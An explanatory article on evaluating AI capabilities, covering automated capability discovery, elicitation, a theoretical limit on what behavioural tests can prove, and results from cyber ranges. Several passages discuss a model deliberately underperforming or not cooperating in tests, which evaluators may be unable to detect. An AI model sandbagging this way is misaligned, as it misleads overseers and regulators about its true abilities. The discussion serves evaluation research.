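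2. It proposes a new family of tasks and writes code with instructions, specific examples and a way to score the answers. It also tries the tasks on the subject and adjusts their difficulty.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is different in an interesting way.
4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. The software records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness, and adds the tasks to the archive.

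After thousands of rounds, a separate program groups similar tasks into clusters, and the scientist writes a report on each.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o played both parts. It made 5,000 proposals, of which 1,330 passed the test for novelty. These fell into 25 clusters, such as puzzles, code and legal texts. GPT-4o solved a new logic puzzle with 17 clues. But when given the much simpler task of reversing the words of a sentence, capitalising them and replacing "dog" with "cat", it did only the first two steps. A person writing a list of skills would probably not divide them in a way that predicts GPT-4o would find the puzzle easier.

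Human reviewers judged 92% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores mostly agreed with human judgments, with an F1 of 0.86, but were slightly too generous and less reliable on very difficult tasks, which are often the most important ones for safety testing. The experiments covered only single questions in text, so they are weak evidence about agents that take many actions.

The search was still producing new proposals when it stopped. About 20% were new after 5,000 rounds, compared with 27% over the whole run. GPT-4o judged which proposals were new, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but they don't suggest that the list was nearly complete.

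### Do discovered categories stay comparable?

Lu and colleagues also tried Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist, with GPT-4o still as the subject. It found 2,873 new tasks in 46 clusters, many of them more unusual, such as designing a language for creatures that communicate by echolocation. This roughly doubled the list of GPT-4o's capabilities, although GPT-4o had not changed. Repeated runs with the same scientist gave consistent collections, so most of the difference probably came from changing the scientist. Two companies that each used their own model as the scientist therefore could not directly compare their lists.

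Individual tasks are easier to compare than categories. The researchers ran all 1,330 of GPT-4o's tasks on a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, with the same instructions and scoring. Llama did much worse on problems with several steps, but the gap was smaller in creative writing. But this was a fixed list of tasks whose difficulty the scientist had adjusted for GPT-4o. In a new search designed around Llama, the scientist found 1,395 tasks, including simple ones that Llama failed, such as rotating a 3-by-3 grid of numbers. An evaluator can reuse the old tasks to compare models, or search again to find what is new about one of them. Doing both costs more, but each task costs only about ten cents.

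Another approach is to fix a set of features and find which combinations models handle badly. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) label every test question by the information it provides, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it and the required form of the answer. Because the labels describe questions and not models, they stay the same from one model to the next.

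They used these labels to study a model that was poor at competition mathematics. The model failed when a question combined certain operations, such as tracking constraints and checking boundary cases, and arithmetic alone did not explain these failures. Some combinations were harder than their parts would suggest. They then trained the model on examples of the weakest combinations, and the share of problems from a 2026 contest that it solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from zero to 27%. The labels had therefore helped identify weaknesses that were useful to train on, but scoring each operation separately would have missed them.

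### When a low score does not mean a missing ability

All these methods show what a model did in a test. Safety evaluators often want to claim that a model cannot do something, which is justified only if the test brought out the best the model could do. Elicitation is the effort to bring out that best performance through better prompts, tools or training.

Li and colleagues describe a test score that made a model seem worse at reasoning than it was. After some further training, the model's score on a set of difficult reasoning problems fell by 47%, to 25. The model had often given the right answer and then kept writing, because a mistake in the training had removed the signal that teaches a model where to stop. When the researchers restored the signal and repeated the training on the same data, the model scored 66, higher than before the further training. An evaluator who saw only the score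 of 25 might not have listed reasoning among the model's abilities.

Results also depend on the number of attempts. Before the mathematics training, the other model in the study solved almost none of the problems in a 2025 contest on a single try, but solved about 7% of them at least once in 128 tries. The second figure is the relevant one if a single success would be dangerous.

A negative result is more convincing when evaluators have tried harder to elicit the ability, but they cannot be sure they tried the prompt or tool that would have worked. The model might also not be cooperating, a problem that more effort may not solve.

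### Mahran's one-sided bound

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) asks what an evaluator could establish about a model even with unlimited time to test it. In this theory, every agent sorts possible inputs into groups and cannot tell apart the inputs within a group, so it must respond to all of them in the same way. The same is true of the evaluator, whether a person or a program.

Suppose there are four paint samples, and the evaluator can tell red from blue but sees no difference between two shades of the same colour. The evaluator shows the model a sample, and the model has to return one that looks the same to the evaluator.

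| Model | Samples it cannot tell apart | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coarser than the evaluator | All four | Must fail on either the reds or the blues |
| Equal to the evaluator | Scarlet and crimson; navy and royal blue | Can pass |
| Finer than the evaluator | None | Can pass |

A model that passes on all four samples must be able to tell red from blue. That sets a lower limit on what it can distinguish, but no upper limit, because the second and third models can give identical answers. An evaluator who can tell scarlet from crimson could raise the lower limit, but would have the same difficulty with still finer distinctions.

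A failure is harder to interpret. The first model fails because it cannot tell red from blue, but the third could also fail if it did not use what it can see. So a failure shows that a model lacks the distinction only if the model cooperates, meaning that it passes whenever it can. Harding and Sharadin's definition of ability has a similar condition, that the model must be trying. Mahran finds that an evaluator who sees only behaviour cannot always confirm that this condition holds.

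The theory depends on some strong assumptions:

- The model's reply depends only on the current input as the model perceives it, so it remembers nothing from earlier questions. Any randomness counts as part of the input.
- The evaluator tries every input within the scope of the claim.
- An acceptable reply exists for every input, and replies reach the evaluator unchanged.
- The finer model knows what the evaluator can distinguish and is able to work out the necessary replies.

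The first assumption excludes the many agents that have memory. The last is also demanding, since Mahran proves that suitable replies exist but not that any real model could find them, and an imperfect attempt might be detected. The result therefore establishes a limit on what tests can prove, but doesn't show how often models withhold an ability.

It is also about telling things apart, which is only part of doing a task well. A model that can distinguish a fair contract from an unfair one may still write a poor review of either. But if two contracts need different advice and the model cannot tell them apart, it will give the wrong advice on at least one.

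Researchers can train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to check whether the model represents a particular distinction. A positive result shows that it does, but the model may also represent the distinction in a way the probe can't detect. Combining methods helps only if each can detect something the others miss. An evaluator also can't treat failure as a sign that a model is holding back, because models that lack the distinction fail too.

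The possibility that an agent deliberately underperformed on a test matters more for some claims than for others. If an agent listed in a directory fails at translating Finnish, a buyer has little reason to suspect that it failed on purpose and can reasonably choose another agent. A developer who tells a regulator that a model could not help with an attack needs separate evidence that the model performed as well as it could in the tests. A skill's absence from a list is even weaker evidence of inability than a failed test, because the skill may be missing only because nobody tested it.

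### How quickly a "cannot" goes out of date

Even a correct statement about what models cannot do may soon be out of date. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. It runs these tests in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses for an attacker to find. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete. It has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

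Until April 2026, no model had completed it. AISI then reported that Claude Mythos Preview had done so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. A label that recorded only whether a model had finished would have been "no" for Opus 4.6 and would have left out that it was getting halfway. GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports.

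Results from the security company Irregular also show a large jump from one generation of models to the next. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | None solved | None solved |

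Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in AISI's testing, so the claim that no AI model can complete it is no longer true. The bottom row of Irregular's table could go out of date in the same way, so a label based on it needs a date and the names of the models tested.
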